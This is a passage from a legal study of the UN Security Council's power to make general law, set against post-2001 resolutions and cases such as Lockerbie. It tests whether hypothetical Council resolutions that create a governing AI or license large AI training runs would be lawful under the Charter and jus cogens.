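The next dispute is over remedies. Article 41 says the Council's measures "may include" the ones listed, and defenders of Council legislation read those words as broadly as the Tadić judges did. Opponents answer that however broad the choice of measures, their purpose is to enforce peace in a crisis. Musmeci sides with the Italian jurist Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who thought that the Council could set aside states' rights where an enforcement action required it but could not make law. The distinction is hard to apply because the Council has the same reason for ordering a state to freeze a terrorist's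 bank account as for ordering it to make such freezing possible, which is to prevent an attack.

Elberling (2005), in *The Ultra Vires Character of Legislative Action by the Security Council*, argues from the Charter's division of labour. As Musmeci summarises the argument, Articles 10, 11 and 13 give the General Assembly the job of discussing general principles of cooperation and encouraging the development of international law, so the Council usurps the Assembly's role when it writes general rules. But the Assembly can only make recommendations. If the Council may not make binding general rules either, no UN organ can, and a treaty is the only way to make them. The drafters may well have wanted that, but the articles Elberling relies on do not forbid the Council to act when it has found a threat to the peace.

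Another objection is that Council legislation bypasses state consent. A state can normally stay out of a treaty, and it can escape a new customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule forms. Marschik points out that Council legislation removes both options and also departs from the legal equality of states in making law, since fifteen governments legislate for everyone else. Defenders answer that states consented in advance, in Article 25. States did agree there to obey decisions about peace and security, but it is fair to ask whether anyone in 1945 understood that to include domestic criminal law.

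Szasz, a former UN lawyer, took a mostly practical view. He wrote that the Council "broke new ground" with resolution 1373 and welcomed it because treaty-making had fallen behind the world's needs. Musmeci also cites him for observing that the Charter does not assign law-making powers to the Council, so calling him a defender of the resolution's legality would be too simple. Eric Rosand, an American government lawyer, was clearer that the resolutions were within the Council's powers, but according to Musmeci, he too conceded that the best reasons for them were pragmatic.

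The usefulness of general lawmaking by the Council does not prove that it is legal, and its defenders' best evidence is probably how states have acted since 2001. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way parties apply a treaty can help show what the treaty means if it establishes that they agree on the interpretation. Hinojosa Martínez examined the Charter's history and states' reactions and concluded that the Council does have a legislative capacity. Musmeci accepts the same kind of argument but concludes that states have agreed to general rules only against terrorism.

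Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, rejects the idea that the Council has become a legislature or is part of a world government. Wang nevertheless treats resolutions 1373, 1540 and 1422 as binding. Wang considers them cases of *détournement de pouvoir*, a French administrative law term for using a real power for a purpose other than the one it was given for, but does not consider them ultra vires.

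Wang's view is uncomfortable because it would require states to obey a misuse of power indefinitely, as the UN has no court with a general power to annul resolutions. In France, the doctrine exists so that a court can annul a decision for this kind of misuse. Wang's view may still describe fairly well what states have done. They complained about resolution 1540, but most of them then wrote the laws it required.

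On balance, the Council probably can legislate in response to a real and urgent threat, but this power rests more on practice than on the text of the UN Charter. The details of that practice therefore matter, including the occasions when states refused to extend it.

### The record after 2001

In July 2002 the Council used its Chapter VII powers to protect American peacekeepers from the new International Criminal Court. The United States had not joined the court and was blocking the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia. Resolution 1422 asked the court not to proceed for a year against personnel from non-member states serving in UN operations. The Council said it intended to renew the request every year.

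The court's statute lets the Council defer a case, but states disputed whether the Council could defer a whole class of cases that did not yet exist. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa protested in a joint letter on the day of the vote. The Council renewed the arrangement once, in 2003, and the United States gave up seeking a second renewal in 2004. Resolution 1422 imposed few duties on states generally, so it fits poorly with the other resolutions discussed here, but it is a good example of a powerful state using general wording to obtain an exemption for its own people.

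The Council returned to terrorism in 2014, when thousands of foreigners were travelling to join Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. Resolution 2178 requires every state to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism or to fund such travel. President Obama chaired the meeting, and more than 100 states sponsored the text. Resolution 2396 of December 2017 added administrative duties. States must collect data on airline passengers before they land and develop systems for collecting fingerprints and other biometric data. Sixty-six states sponsored the resolution. Egypt voted for it but complained of "new and costly obligations on all States".

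Musmeci regards these resolutions as bolder than the earlier ones because many of the duties they imposed were not already in any treaty. Even so, the resolutions met almost no legal objection. Musmeci's more cynical explanation is that governments like broad mandates against terrorism because they can use them against domestic opponents.

Wang, however, finds that the Council learned its lesson from resolution 1540 and has mostly refrained from legislating since. Musmeci counts four legislative resolutions between 2014 and 2019. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the Council kept legislating on terrorism but not on other subjects.

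Weapons in space were the most relevant test, because the danger lay mostly in the future and the major powers were competing over the technology. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a draft resolution that affirmed the existing treaty ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and urged states not to develop weapons for that purpose. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia wanted a text covering all weapons in space and put its own draft to the vote in May. It received seven votes in favor, seven against and one abstention, two votes short of adoption.

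Neither draft invoked Chapter VII or would have required states to pass criminal laws, so the Council failed to agree on measures much weaker than resolution 1540. Wang concludes that changes in world politics have made any growth of the Council's legislative powers impossible. That is a strong claim, given how quickly a shock changed the politics of terrorism in September 2001, but a drafter could not count on the votes.

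The Council can bind all states without securing their compliance. Wang cites a total of 64,076 possible measures that the committee on resolution 1540 used in its 2016 review, which comes to 332 for each of the UN's 193 members. They range from criminal penalties to rules on storing particular materials. More than 180 states have filed at least one report, but a report may describe a law that nobody enforces. Stromseth made the same point about resolution 1373, and added that its committee had no money of its own to help poorer states build the capacity it asked of them.

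### A clause on training runs

Resolution 1540 is the best model for a general rule on AI. It deals with private actors and with technology that has peaceful uses, and it tells governments to control both through national law. A clause that followed it might read:

> Acting under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Security Council
>
> 1. Decides that all states shall adopt and enforce laws forbidding any person to begin an AI training run above the size set in the annex without a licence from the state where the computing takes place;
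> 2. Decides that all states shall make an unlicensed run a serious criminal offence;
> 3. Decides that no state shall grant a licence unless an independent examiner has approved the developer's plans for testing, securing and shutting down the system;
> 4. Calls upon all states to report to a committee of the Council within six months on the laws they have adopted;
> 5. Decides that these duties shall end after five years unless the Council renews them.

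The first two paragraphs each have a close precedent. Resolution 1540 already requires controls on exporting dangerous goods, which governments normally run by licensing, and resolutions 1373 and 2178 require new criminal offences. Paragraph 3 is more demanding than anything in resolution 1540, which requires only "appropriate effective" laws and lets states decide what those are. Without paragraph 3, a government could license every run with little review. The time limit in paragraph 5 makes the clause milder than the resolutions it is modelled on, which have no time limit.

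If the Council had made a properly narrow finding about dangerous AI, this clause would probably be lawful. It has a stronger precedent than anything else in either imagined resolution. It also meets Talmon's condition of a "genuine link" between the measure and the maintenance of peace, provided that the danger does come from large training runs. If developers learn to build equally dangerous systems with much less computing power, the link would weaken and the Council would have to change the annex.

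The most serious objection a state could still raise is Musmeci's, that states have accepted Council legislation only on terrorism. But resolution 1540 covers private possession of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons whether or not the owner is a terrorist, and the Council has repeatedly reaffirmed it. In 2022 it extended the resolution's committee for another ten years. This is decent evidence that the practice extends beyond terrorism, though only to one other subject.

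An objector could also point out that many companies claim a right to train AI models, and their governments want them to, whereas almost nobody claims a right to make nerve gas privately. Resolution 2396 helps a little in answering this objection, because the duty to collect passenger data was new for many countries and fell on a legal business. But checking airline passengers is much less contentious than deciding who may develop a major technology.

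To meet the Swiss test of exceptional circumstances and urgent need, supporters of the clause would also have to show that a treaty would come too late. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for this. But the Secretary-General is asking governments to negotiate a framework through the General Assembly's bodies, and a state could reasonably ask why the Council should legislate before that has been tried. The argument for urgency would be stronger after a failed negotiation or a serious accident.

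Resolution 1540 also has a gap as a model, which matters more for AI than it did for weapons. If the clause borrowed the resolution's definition of a non-state actor, it would exempt anyone acting under a government's lawful authority. A military laboratory, or a company working for one, could then train any AI system it wanted. The clause drafted above applies to "any person" to avoid this, but a government is unlikely to prosecute its own defence ministry. A duty on governments to limit their own AI programmes would be closer to disarmament than to resolution 1540, and states would have strong reason to treat it as new.

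Enforcement might be easier than for resolution 1540 in one respect. Small quantities of a pathogen can pass through any port, whereas a very large training run needs a lot of electricity and specialised chips, which only some countries have in quantity. At first, the Council would need good laws in perhaps a few dozen countries. However, a government that declined to enforce the clause might attract data centres from countries that enforced it.

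### Rules that someone else keeps writing

States could implement this clause without a governing AI. National officials would issue the licences, prosecutors would charge offenders, and the Council's committee would read the reports. An AI system might help any of them, but no state would have to obey it.

In resolutions 1373 and 1540, the Council wrote each rule once, in a public text, and left each government to turn it into law. Governments could choose the penalties and the ministry in charge, and parliaments usually had to vote. The resolutions' committees can ask for reports and criticise them, but cannot add to the crimes the resolutions list. When the Council wanted to cover foreign fighters, it adopted a new resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed.

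A governing AI would take over some or all of this. Under the narrow mandate, it would issue the licences itself, so national regulators would lose the part of the job that resolution 1540 left to them. The Council would still set the size above which a training run needs a licence. But if the AI refused one application because the developer planned to use data on viruses, and then refused forty more for the same reason, developers everywhere would soon understand that there was a rule against such data, although the Council had never discussed it. Courts and regulators regularly make law this way, so the Council would need to review the pattern of the AI's decisions as well as individual orders.

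Under the broad mandate, the AI could announce rules directly, so no one would need to infer them from cases. It could require every state to license smaller runs in January, ban a type of chip in March and rewrite its drone laws in June. None of these rules would have gone to a vote, yet each would bind countries that might have supported the founding resolution expecting something quite different.

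The Council has partial precedents for letting another body set the details of its rules. In its 2006 sanctions on North Korea, it let a committee add to the list of goods that states may not sell there, though the committee consisted of the Council's own members and the list targeted one country. In resolution 2396, the Council tied its passenger-data rules to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, and urged the agency to write a new standard, which it did in 2020.

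The ICAO example comes closest, because the rules apply worldwide and experts will keep revising them. But ICAO is an organisation of states with its own treaty. Its governing council adopts the standards by vote, and a government that cannot comply with one may normally notify ICAO of the difference. Under the broad mandate, the AI would answer to no such body, and states would have no way to notify differences from its rules.

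### From legislating to creating a legislator

Supporters of a governing AI would argue that if the Council may make general law, and may create bodies to help it keep the peace, it can also create a body that makes general law. They could cite the UN missions that made law for Kosovo and East Timor, and add that the technology changes faster than ambassadors can negotiate.

Those missions replaced local institutions that had collapsed. They show that a UN organ can legislate, but not that it can do so over a working government such as France's.

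Having an AI write the rules also raises a logical problem, because the best arguments for the Council's power to legislate rely on the Council's own judgment. The Council has to find a threat and judge that a general rule is necessary to meet it, and it must establish Talmon's link between the measure and the threat each time it acts. If an AI writes the rules, the Council makes that judgment only once, before the rules exist.

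The International Court of Justice has held since 1949 that the UN has powers the Charter does not mention if they are essential to its duties. That doctrine gives some support to a technical body that updates thresholds, if no slower method would work, but very little to a general legislator. The Council can already revise its rules by adopting new ones, as it did for foreign fighters, and when it fails to agree, the reason is usually politics rather than a shortage of time. A power to get around disagreement among its members is not obviously essential, because the Charter gives that disagreement legal effect through the veto.

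In 1945, a committee at the San Francisco conference voted 26 to 1 against a plan for a world legislature. The Philippines had proposed that the General Assembly enact rules of international law, which would bind all members once a majority of the Security Council approved them. If the Council did nothing for thirty days, the rules would take effect anyway. *On the Quasi-Legislative Competence of the General Assembly* reproduces the text of the proposal.

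The Philippine plan closely resembles an arrangement in which a governing AI's orders stand unless the Council overrules them. In both cases another body writes the rules and the Council's silence counts as approval. But the Philippines wanted to give lawmaking power to an assembly of all the member states, which is a much more natural legislator than a computer program. It would be strange if the conference had refused that power to the Assembly while leaving the Council free to confer it on anyone it chose.

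The vote does not fully settle the matter, because it concerned all of international law rather than a limited technical field, and because later practice can change how states read a treaty. But practice since 2001 also gives little support for lawmaking by the Council. Several governments accepted resolution 1540 only because it was exceptional, and Wood and Sthoeger, who defend the resolution's legality, warn that states may stop complying if the Council starts to legislate routinely. That risk would apply to a body whose whole purpose is to issue new rules, since it would legislate routinely.

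Tsagourias doubts that legal limits can stop the growth of UN powers, since no court reliably enforces them. He proposes a more useful way to divide the work, a principle of subsidiarity under which the UN should legislate only where it is better placed than states to do so, and should intrude on them no more than necessary. The Council might then set a worldwide threshold for training runs, because a country acting alone would only drive developers elsewhere, while states would still choose the penalties and procedures. An AI with power to rewrite the rules for all states would have to be better placed than the Council and national governments together, and nobody has yet shown that one would be.

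A drafter who wanted the speed of an AI without giving it the power to make law could let it only propose rules. The AI might recommend a new threshold, with its evidence, and the Council would adopt it, change it or let the proposal lapse. The Council's silence would then count as a refusal, the reverse of the 1945 plan. This process would be slower than an AI acting alone, and the permanent members would keep their veto over every change. But each rule would be a decision of the Council, so states would have to obey it for the same reason they have to obey resolution 1540.

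## What the Charter and higher rules of law forbid

The Council's power to make general rules would not give a governing AI a legal basis if another rule forbade what the resolution did. The possible restrictions come from Articles 1 and 2 of the Charter, human rights law and jus cogens. Some lawyers have thought that hardly any of them bind the Council when it acts under Chapter VII.

### The case for an almost unlimited Council

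The Charter's text supports this view better than one might expect. Under the first purpose in Article 1, the UN is to take "effective collective measures" against threats to the peace and to settle disputes peacefully "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law". Only the part on disputes mentions international law, so the Council seems free to override legal rights when it acts against a threat.

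At San Francisco, Egypt proposed moving those words to cover both parts. Opponents said this would make the Council less effective, and the amendment fell short of the required two-thirds majority. Belgium proposed letting states ask the world court whether the Council had infringed their "essential rights". It withdrew the proposal after the great powers assured it that the recommendations it was worried about would not be binding.

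Several prominent lawyers concluded that the Council stood largely outside the law. According to *The Security Council and International Law*, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen wrote in 1950 that the Council could enforce a decision it considered just even if existing law did not support it. John Foster Dulles, who had advised the American delegation in 1945, thought the Council was a law unto itself. The American scholar Michael Reisman later argued that the system was meant to operate at the discretion of the permanent members, a view that *The Acts of the Security Council* (Orakhelashvili, 2007) reports and rejects.

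Few lawyers now defend the view that the Security Council is unbound by law. When Gabriël Oosthuizen argued for it in 1999, he told readers that he was playing devil's advocate and meant to "utter half lies". Even he conceded that jus cogens would limit the Council if states properly recognised the concept.

The main objection is that Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. Smaller states also dropped their proposals at San Francisco partly because of assurances from the great powers, including an American delegate's statement that justice and international law would bind the Council in any case. In the Lockerbie case in 1998, Judge Robert Jennings sided with Britain and against judicial interference with the Council, but he wrote that the Council's discretion comes from the law, so it cannot use the law's authority and also "claim to be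 above the law". The Tadić judges had reached the same conclusion.

Egypt's defeat therefore supports only the narrower claim that the Council can set aside ordinary legal rights, such as those under a trade treaty, when it needs to do so to keep the peace. It does not follow that the Council can ignore the Charter, which is the source of that power.

### Purposes and principles

The purposes in Article 1 include respect for self-determination and the promotion of human rights. The principles in Article 2 include good faith and the sovereign equality of states. Since Article 24 refers to both lists, hardly anyone disputes that they apply to the Council, though how much they rule out is disputed.

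The Charter's purposes may rule out very little. Peace is itself the first purpose, and the others are so general that the Council could defend most measures by saying that it had weighed one purpose against another. Orakhelashvili wants a stricter standard and argues that an organisation which expects its members to respect its purposes must respect them too. That seems right, but a drafter still wouldn't know which measures are forbidden. In practice, the purposes would probably rule out only a measure that plainly contradicted them.

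The narrow mandate does not come close to what the Charter and higher rules of law forbid. The broad mandate has a drafting problem, because clause 3 requires the AI to consider only whether a matter is relevant to peace. The AI could not have wider powers than the Council that appointed it, so its orders would be subject to Articles 1 and 2 of the Charter even if the resolution didn't mention them, but a careful drafter would still include those limits. Even with them included, the AI would be the only judge of whether it had respected human rights, because the draft has no review procedure.

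### Sovereign equality and domestic jurisdiction

Under Article 2, the UN is based on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". In a 1970 declaration on friendly relations, the General Assembly said this includes each state's right to choose its own political, social, economic and cultural system. An authority that could overrule any of those choices seems incompatible with this principle.

Supporters of a governing AI could answer that sovereignty includes the freedom to accept obligations, and that states accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN. They could add that the Charter already treats states unequally, since it gives five members a veto. These are good answers for the narrow mandate, which applies the same threshold everywhere and leaves governments free to decide everything else. They are weaker for the broad mandate, because even if the AI treated all states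 equally, states would keep only the freedom it left them.

Article 2(7) gives more specific protection by barring the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", though it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The great powers' draft would have exempted everything the Council did under what became Chapter VII, but Australia persuaded the conference to exempt only "enforcement measures". Australia feared that a country could threaten war over another country's immigration policy and that the Council would then recommend changing the policy to keep the peace.

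An opponent of the narrow mandate could therefore argue that licensing is not enforcement, because sanctions put pressure on a government that has done something wrong, whereas clause 4 would tell every government to regulate an industry. But the Council has already required all states to rewrite their criminal laws on terrorist financing, and few of them said that Article 2(7) prevented it. What counts as a domestic matter can also change, since the Permanent Court of International Justice said in 1923 that it depends on the development of international relations. If the Council has validly found that dangerous AI development threatens other countries, that development is no longer essentially domestic.

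The broad mandate would reach much further. Under it, the AI could order a government to replace its school history books because they encouraged hatred of a neighbour. The books might well make war more likely, but the Council would have made no finding about them, and the order would not enforce any Council decision. Article 2(7)'s exception for enforcement measures would therefore be hard to apply, and the article would probably protect the government.

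### Self-determination and taking part in government

The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects self-government. Article 1 gives all peoples the right to determine their political status freely. Article 25 gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives. The committee that monitors the treaty said in 1996 that public affairs include policy made at the international level. It added that elected representatives must actually exercise governmental power and answer to voters for how they use it.

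A parliament that had to enact whatever an AI ordered would not meet that description, because elections would continue but voters could not remove the AI that made the decisions.

Article 25 of the Covenant is a weaker limit on the Council than it looks, though. The UN is not a party to the treaty, and China has signed but never ratified it. Governments may suspend the right it protects in an emergency. Article 103 of the Charter gives Council decisions priority over treaties, and the Covenant provides that it does not impair the Charter. Orakhelashvili would reply that Article 103 mentions only agreements, so it does not override human rights that are also customary law, but most lawyers read the article more broadly.

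Self-determination is harder for the Council to override because it appears in the Charter and has a good claim to be a peremptory norm (jus cogens). The main difficulty is what it requires, since it belongs to peoples and applies most clearly to colonies and occupied territories. When the International Court of Justice called it a peremptory norm in July 2024, it was discussing foreign occupation. An independent country has already determined its status, and international rules on air travel or nuclear exports do not take that status away.

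The closest guidance on rule by an international body comes from cases such as Kosovo and East Timor. The Institute of International Law's *Territorial Administration by the United Nations and other International Institutions* (2021), a resolution by an association of senior lawyers, accepts that the Council may use Chapter VII to put an administration in charge of a territory or to have one supervise a state's own institutions. It then sets conditions:

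- The administration must be temporary and must return power to the population as soon as possible.
- The population must be able to take part in government in the meantime.
- The mandate should fix the purpose, the fields of activity and the exact duration.
- People whose rights the administration infringes should have somewhere to complain.
- The Council must not impose permanent territorial regulations.

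The resolution is not binding and concerns particular territories, but it would be odd if the Council had to observe these conditions in one small country and not when it placed every country under the same authority. The narrow mandate resembles supervisory administration and meets most of the conditions, though it has no procedure for complaints. The broad mandate meets none of them, and a permanent AI government that no people could leave would probably violate self-determination even on a cautious reading.

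### Jus cogens and the Bosnian arms embargo

Jus cogens has the strongest claim to bind the Council. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) states that a resolution creates no obligations "if and to the extent that they conflict" with such a norm, and the commentary applies this to Chapter VII decisions. Orakhelashvili reasons that states cannot make a valid treaty that permits genocide, so they cannot have used the Charter to give the Council a power to permit it. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over other treaty obligations, but it does not change this, because a resolution creates no obligation to the extent that it conflicts with jus cogens.

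Three permanent members were unhappy with this. The United States wanted to avoid general pronouncements on how jus cogens relates to Article 103. Britain said that no state practice supported refusing to obey a resolution on these grounds. Russia said that the discussion had no basis in practice and could undermine the Council's work. In 2023, the draft resolution before the UN General Assembly only took note of the commission's conclusions and of the "range of comments" from governments. None of the three members claimed that the Council may order genocide, and they were probably worried about states using jus cogens as an excuse to disobey.

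The best-known discussion of an actual conflict between a Council resolution and a higher rule of law concerns the war in Bosnia. In September 1991, before Bosnia became independent, the Council banned arms deliveries to all of Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces had the old Yugoslav army's weapons, while the Bosnian government had few of its own. Bosnia sued Yugoslavia for genocide at the International Court of Justice and asked the court to declare that Bosnia must have the means to obtain arms. The court declined because its jurisdiction covered only claims under the Genocide Convention.

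Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed for the case, went further in a separate opinion at the International Court of Justice (1993). He thought the Council had violated jus cogens by accident, though he did not think it would ever do so deliberately. Because the embargo left Bosnia unable to defend itself, he reasoned, the Council had in effect called on UN members, "albeit unknowingly and assuredly unwillingly", to support genocide to some degree.

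Lauterpacht was much less sure what followed. In strict logic, the embargo might have stopped binding states in relation to Bosnia, leaving them free, but not obliged, to send it weapons. He admitted that several steps in this reasoning were debatable, including whether the embargo had caused the imbalance in arms and whether a resolution becomes void when events bring it into conflict with jus cogens. He preferred to tell the Council that the embargo's validity was in doubt and let it reconsider. The Council kept the embargo until November 1995, when the war was ending.

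Nothing in the narrow mandate comes close to violating the norms on the commission's list, which include the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. Orakhelashvili thinks jus cogens may extend to all fundamental human rights, including the right to a fair hearing. On that view, a company that lost its licence without a hearing might have a claim, which is another reason to provide a hearing.

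Apart from self-determination, the text of the broad mandate does not conflict with jus cogens either, but the orders that follow from it might. Suppose the AI tried to calm a war by stopping all sales of drones and communications equipment to both sides, and one side, already well supplied, began to massacre civilians. The order would have the same defect as the 1991 embargo. In 1993 the Security Council's fifteen members could at least debate whether to lift that embargo, but under the broad mandate only the AI could change its own order.

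Such an order would not invalidate the whole mandate. The International Law Commission says that only the obligations that conflict with jus cogens are not binding, and that the rest of a resolution remains in force if it is separable. Jus cogens would therefore protect people from the worst orders an AI could give, but much less from being governed by an AI at all.

### Necessity and proportionality

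Article 42 lets the Council use such force "as may be necessary" to maintain or restore peace. Article 41, the basis for both imagined resolutions, has no such words. Necessity arguably applies anyway, because the Council may act only to maintain or restore peace, and a measure far beyond what peace requires must have some other aim. The German lawyer Matthias Herdegen includes proportionality among the Council's limits but doubts that so broad a principle restrains it much in practice. Orakhelashvili suggests that the Council should not use Chapter VII at all when states can deal with a problem without it.

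The usual reply is that the Council chooses its own means, and judges have been reluctant to second-guess them. Even so, a modest version of the principle still holds, which requires the Council to have some reason to think that milder measures would fail. A drafter could meet this requirement by recording in the preamble what states had already tried.

The threshold and the five-year limit keep the narrow mandate fairly restrained, but they do not justify having an AI make the decisions instead of a licensing office run by people. Supporters would need evidence that human inspectors are too slow or too few. The broad mandate fails even the modest version of the proportionality test, because nobody can judge whether a measure is proportionate to a threat when the resolution specifies neither.

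### Amending the Charter without Article 108

Even if each of these objections can be answered separately, the broad mandate may still exceed the Council's powers by replacing the UN's constitution. Article 108 reserves changes to the Charter for the members as a whole and requires two-thirds of them, now 129, to ratify, including all five permanent members. If nine governments on the Council could make the same change by resolution, Article 108 would have little point.

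The broad mandate would change several articles in substance without changing their wording. Article 23 sets which states sit on the Council, Article 24 gives those states the main responsibility for peace, and Article 27 sets how they vote. Under the mandate, decisions binding the world would come from a body with no member states and no votes. In 1965 members amended the Charter to enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen and raise the required majority from seven votes to nine. If adding two votes to the majority took an amendment, removing the vote altogether presumably would too.

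The Council could still pass its own resolutions, as supporters would point out, and that would matter a good deal if the mandate were temporary. But the mandate would have no end date and the Council could not overrule the AI, so the Council would be one of two bodies able to bind the world, and probably the less active one. The narrow mandate avoids this problem because the Council keeps all its powers and the scheme lapses unless the Council renews it.

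### How far practice can change the Charter

One difficulty for the argument from Article 108 is that the UN has changed in important ways without amending the Charter. The rule that a permanent member's abstention is not a veto grew out of the Council's early practice, and the International Court of Justice accepted it in 1971 because UN members had generally accepted it. The UN also conducts peacekeeping operations, which the Charter does not mention. In 1950 the General Assembly gave itself a procedure for recommending collective action, including force, when a veto blocks the Council. Article 23 still lists the Soviet Union as a permanent member, although Russia took over the seat in 1991.

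The lawyer Mahnoush Arsanjani studied this record for the Institute of International Law in *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*. Arsanjani describes some of these interpretations as, in effect, amendments and finds that legal control over them is absent or ineffective. The founders deliberately gave no organ final authority to interpret the Charter. An interpretation that members generally accept becomes authoritative even if some disagree.

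This study led to the Institute of International Law's resolution *Limits to Evolutive Interpretation of the Constituent Instruments of the Organizations* (2021), which lets organisations reinterpret their founding treaties to meet current challenges and fill unforeseen gaps. Advanced AI is a fair example of a challenge that nobody foresaw in 1945. An interpretation is presumed valid when members generally agree on it. But it must fit the treaty's object and purpose, and it may not violate jus cogens, which the institute takes to include fundamental human rights.

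These earlier changes are good support for the narrow mandate, which adapts existing powers to a new technology, but much weaker support for the broad one. Most of them filled a gap or helped the existing organs to function, and all of them left states in charge. The 1950 procedure was perhaps the boldest, but it moved influence from the Security Council's members (eleven then, fifteen now) to all UN members, and the General Assembly could still only make recommendations. Arsanjani also notes that organisations have been cautious with provisions that specifically limit their powers, and that restricting the rights of UN members would require an amendment under Article 108.

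Practice can support a reading of the Charter only after states have accepted that practice, so the first resolution of this kind could not rely on it. States would also have to accept the change freely. Under clause 5 the AI could order sanctions against governments that disobeyed, so years of obedience might show only that they feared the AI.

Still, the amendment argument would probably weaken with time. It is now settled law that an abstention counts as a concurring vote, although this once looked like a plain contradiction of the Charter's text. If nearly every government willingly obeyed an AI for thirty years, lawyers might well conclude that the Charter had come to allow it. A government that objected on these grounds would therefore need to do so early and in public.

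### Sorting the clauses

The table applies these limits, together with the earlier conditions on findings, new bodies and delegation, to the clauses as drafted.

| Clause | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | **Disputed.** The Council has wide discretion, but "uncontrolled" is vague and covers much harmless work. | **Disputed.** The same discretion applies, but the conflicts that AI "may cause or worsen" could be almost any conflicts. |
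| 2. Body | **Probably lawful.** Article 41 is wide enough for a licensing body, and Article 29 does not require an organ to consist of people. | **Disputed.** An organ may help the Council keep the peace, but Article 24 gives the main responsibility to the Council. |
| 3. Powers | **Disputed.** The Council fixes the threshold but gives no grounds for refusing a licence. | **Probably unlawful.** The AI decides what affects peace, which is the Council's task under Article 39, and can intervene in domestic matters. |
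| 4. Duty of states | **Probably lawful,** provided that clause 3 is. The duty comes from a Council decision and concerns one activity. | **Probably unlawful.** States agreed to obey the Council, not every order of a body that replaces it. |
| 5. Enforcement | **Probably lawful.** Only the Council can impose sanctions. | **Probably unlawful.** The AI could punish states without any Council finding about them. |
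| 6. Review | **Probably lawful.** The Council keeps the final say, though it needs technical staff to use it. | **Probably unlawful.** The Council gives up the control that delegation requires. |
| 7. End | **Probably lawful.** Five years is temporary, and renewal takes a new vote. | **Disputed.** Resolutions 1373 and 1540 have no end date either, but neither set up a government. |

The changes already suggested to clauses 1 and 3 would settle most of the doubts about the narrow mandate.

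The broad mandate is much harder to repair because each of its faults makes the others worse. A resolution without an end date is tolerable when the Council has written its rules, and a wide power is less alarming when someone can overrule its holder. Adding an end date would answer much of the argument from Article 108, but the AI would still be making the Council's findings for it. To fix that, the drafter would have to specify the threat, limit the AI's orders to that threat and restore the Council's power to overrule them. The broad mandate would then be close to the narrow one.

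## Who could declare the resolution unlawful or refuse to obey it

Four of the broad mandate's seven clauses are probably unlawful, but no court has a general power to annul them. In many countries, someone who thinks a government decree is invalid can ask a judge to quash it so that it binds nobody, but the UN has no such procedure. At the San Francisco conference, Belgium proposed referring disagreements between UN organs about the Charter's meaning to the International Court of Justice, but the conference rejected the proposal.

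Gaetano Morelli, an Italian judge on that court, argued in 1962 that a UN decision must be either fully valid or void from the start, because nobody can annul it. In national law, by contrast, a flawed decision usually stands until a court annuls it. Morelli thought only very serious flaws could make a UN decision void, but someone still has to decide whether it is. In practice, a resolution stays in force until the Council ends it. But a judge may decline to apply it in a particular case, and governments may stop obeying it, so the same order could have effect in some countries and not in others.

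### The presumption of validity

Morelli was writing about a dispute over paying for UN forces. The Soviet Union refused to pay for those in the Middle East and the Congo, and France refused to pay for those in the Congo. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization", which all members must share. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the judges said by nine votes to five that they were.

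The reasoning of the International Court of Justice (1962) favours whoever defends a UN decision. When the UN can plausibly say that an action serves one of its stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires", or beyond its powers. Each organ must also determine its own jurisdiction, "in the first place at least". Even action by the wrong organ might bind the UN in its dealings with outsiders, much as a company may have to honour a contract that its agent had no authority to sign.

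Both mandates would start with this presumption, because keeping the peace is the UN's first purpose. An objecting state would have to show what was wrong with the resolution. But the judges also said that the UN's purposes and powers have limits, and a flaw such as the broad mandate's lack of controls could rebut the presumption.

The court's 1971 opinion on Namibia shows how judges can examine a resolution while denying that they review it. South Africa had governed the territory under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and in 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. South Africa argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The International Court of Justice (1971) wrote that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over UN organs, but it then considered the objections one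 at a time, rejected them, and told states to obey the resolution. It could hardly have told them to obey if it had accepted one of the objections.

The judges also said in the opinion that Article 25 covers all the Council's decisions, including those outside Chapter VII, but that one must study the wording of each resolution to see whether it binds. The wording of an AI's orders would matter for the same reason, since an order that "urged" a government to halt a training run might create no duty.

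### Libya's treaty against the Council's resolution

The court came closest to ruling on a Chapter VII resolution in the Lockerbie cases. In November 1991 American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans with the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103, which killed 270 people. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand the men over. Libya said it had opened its own investigation and relied on the Montreal Convention, a 1971 aviation security treaty that requires a state to either extradite or prosecute a suspect found on its territory.

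On 3 March 1992 Libya sued both countries and asked the court for an urgent order against coercion. The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions from 15 April.

On 14 April 1992, the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. In its order in the American case, *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), the court found that the duty to carry out Council decisions extended "prima facie" to resolution 748, and that Article 103 gave that duty priority over the Convention. It added that it was not definitively deciding the resolution's legal effect. The American scholar Franck read the order as implicitly assuming that the court has a right of review. That reading is possible, but a provisional order of a few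 paragraphs is weak support for such a large power.

Six years later Britain argued that the resolutions had left the Court nothing to decide. The International Court of Justice (1998) disagreed, holding by thirteen votes to three that it had jurisdiction and by twelve to four that Libya's claim was admissible, since Libya had filed it before the Council adopted resolution 748. The judges voted ten to six to leave the effect of the resolutions for the main hearing, because ruling on it would largely decide the case. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999 for trial by Scottish judges in the Netherlands, and the parties dropped the case in 2003 before the main hearing took place.

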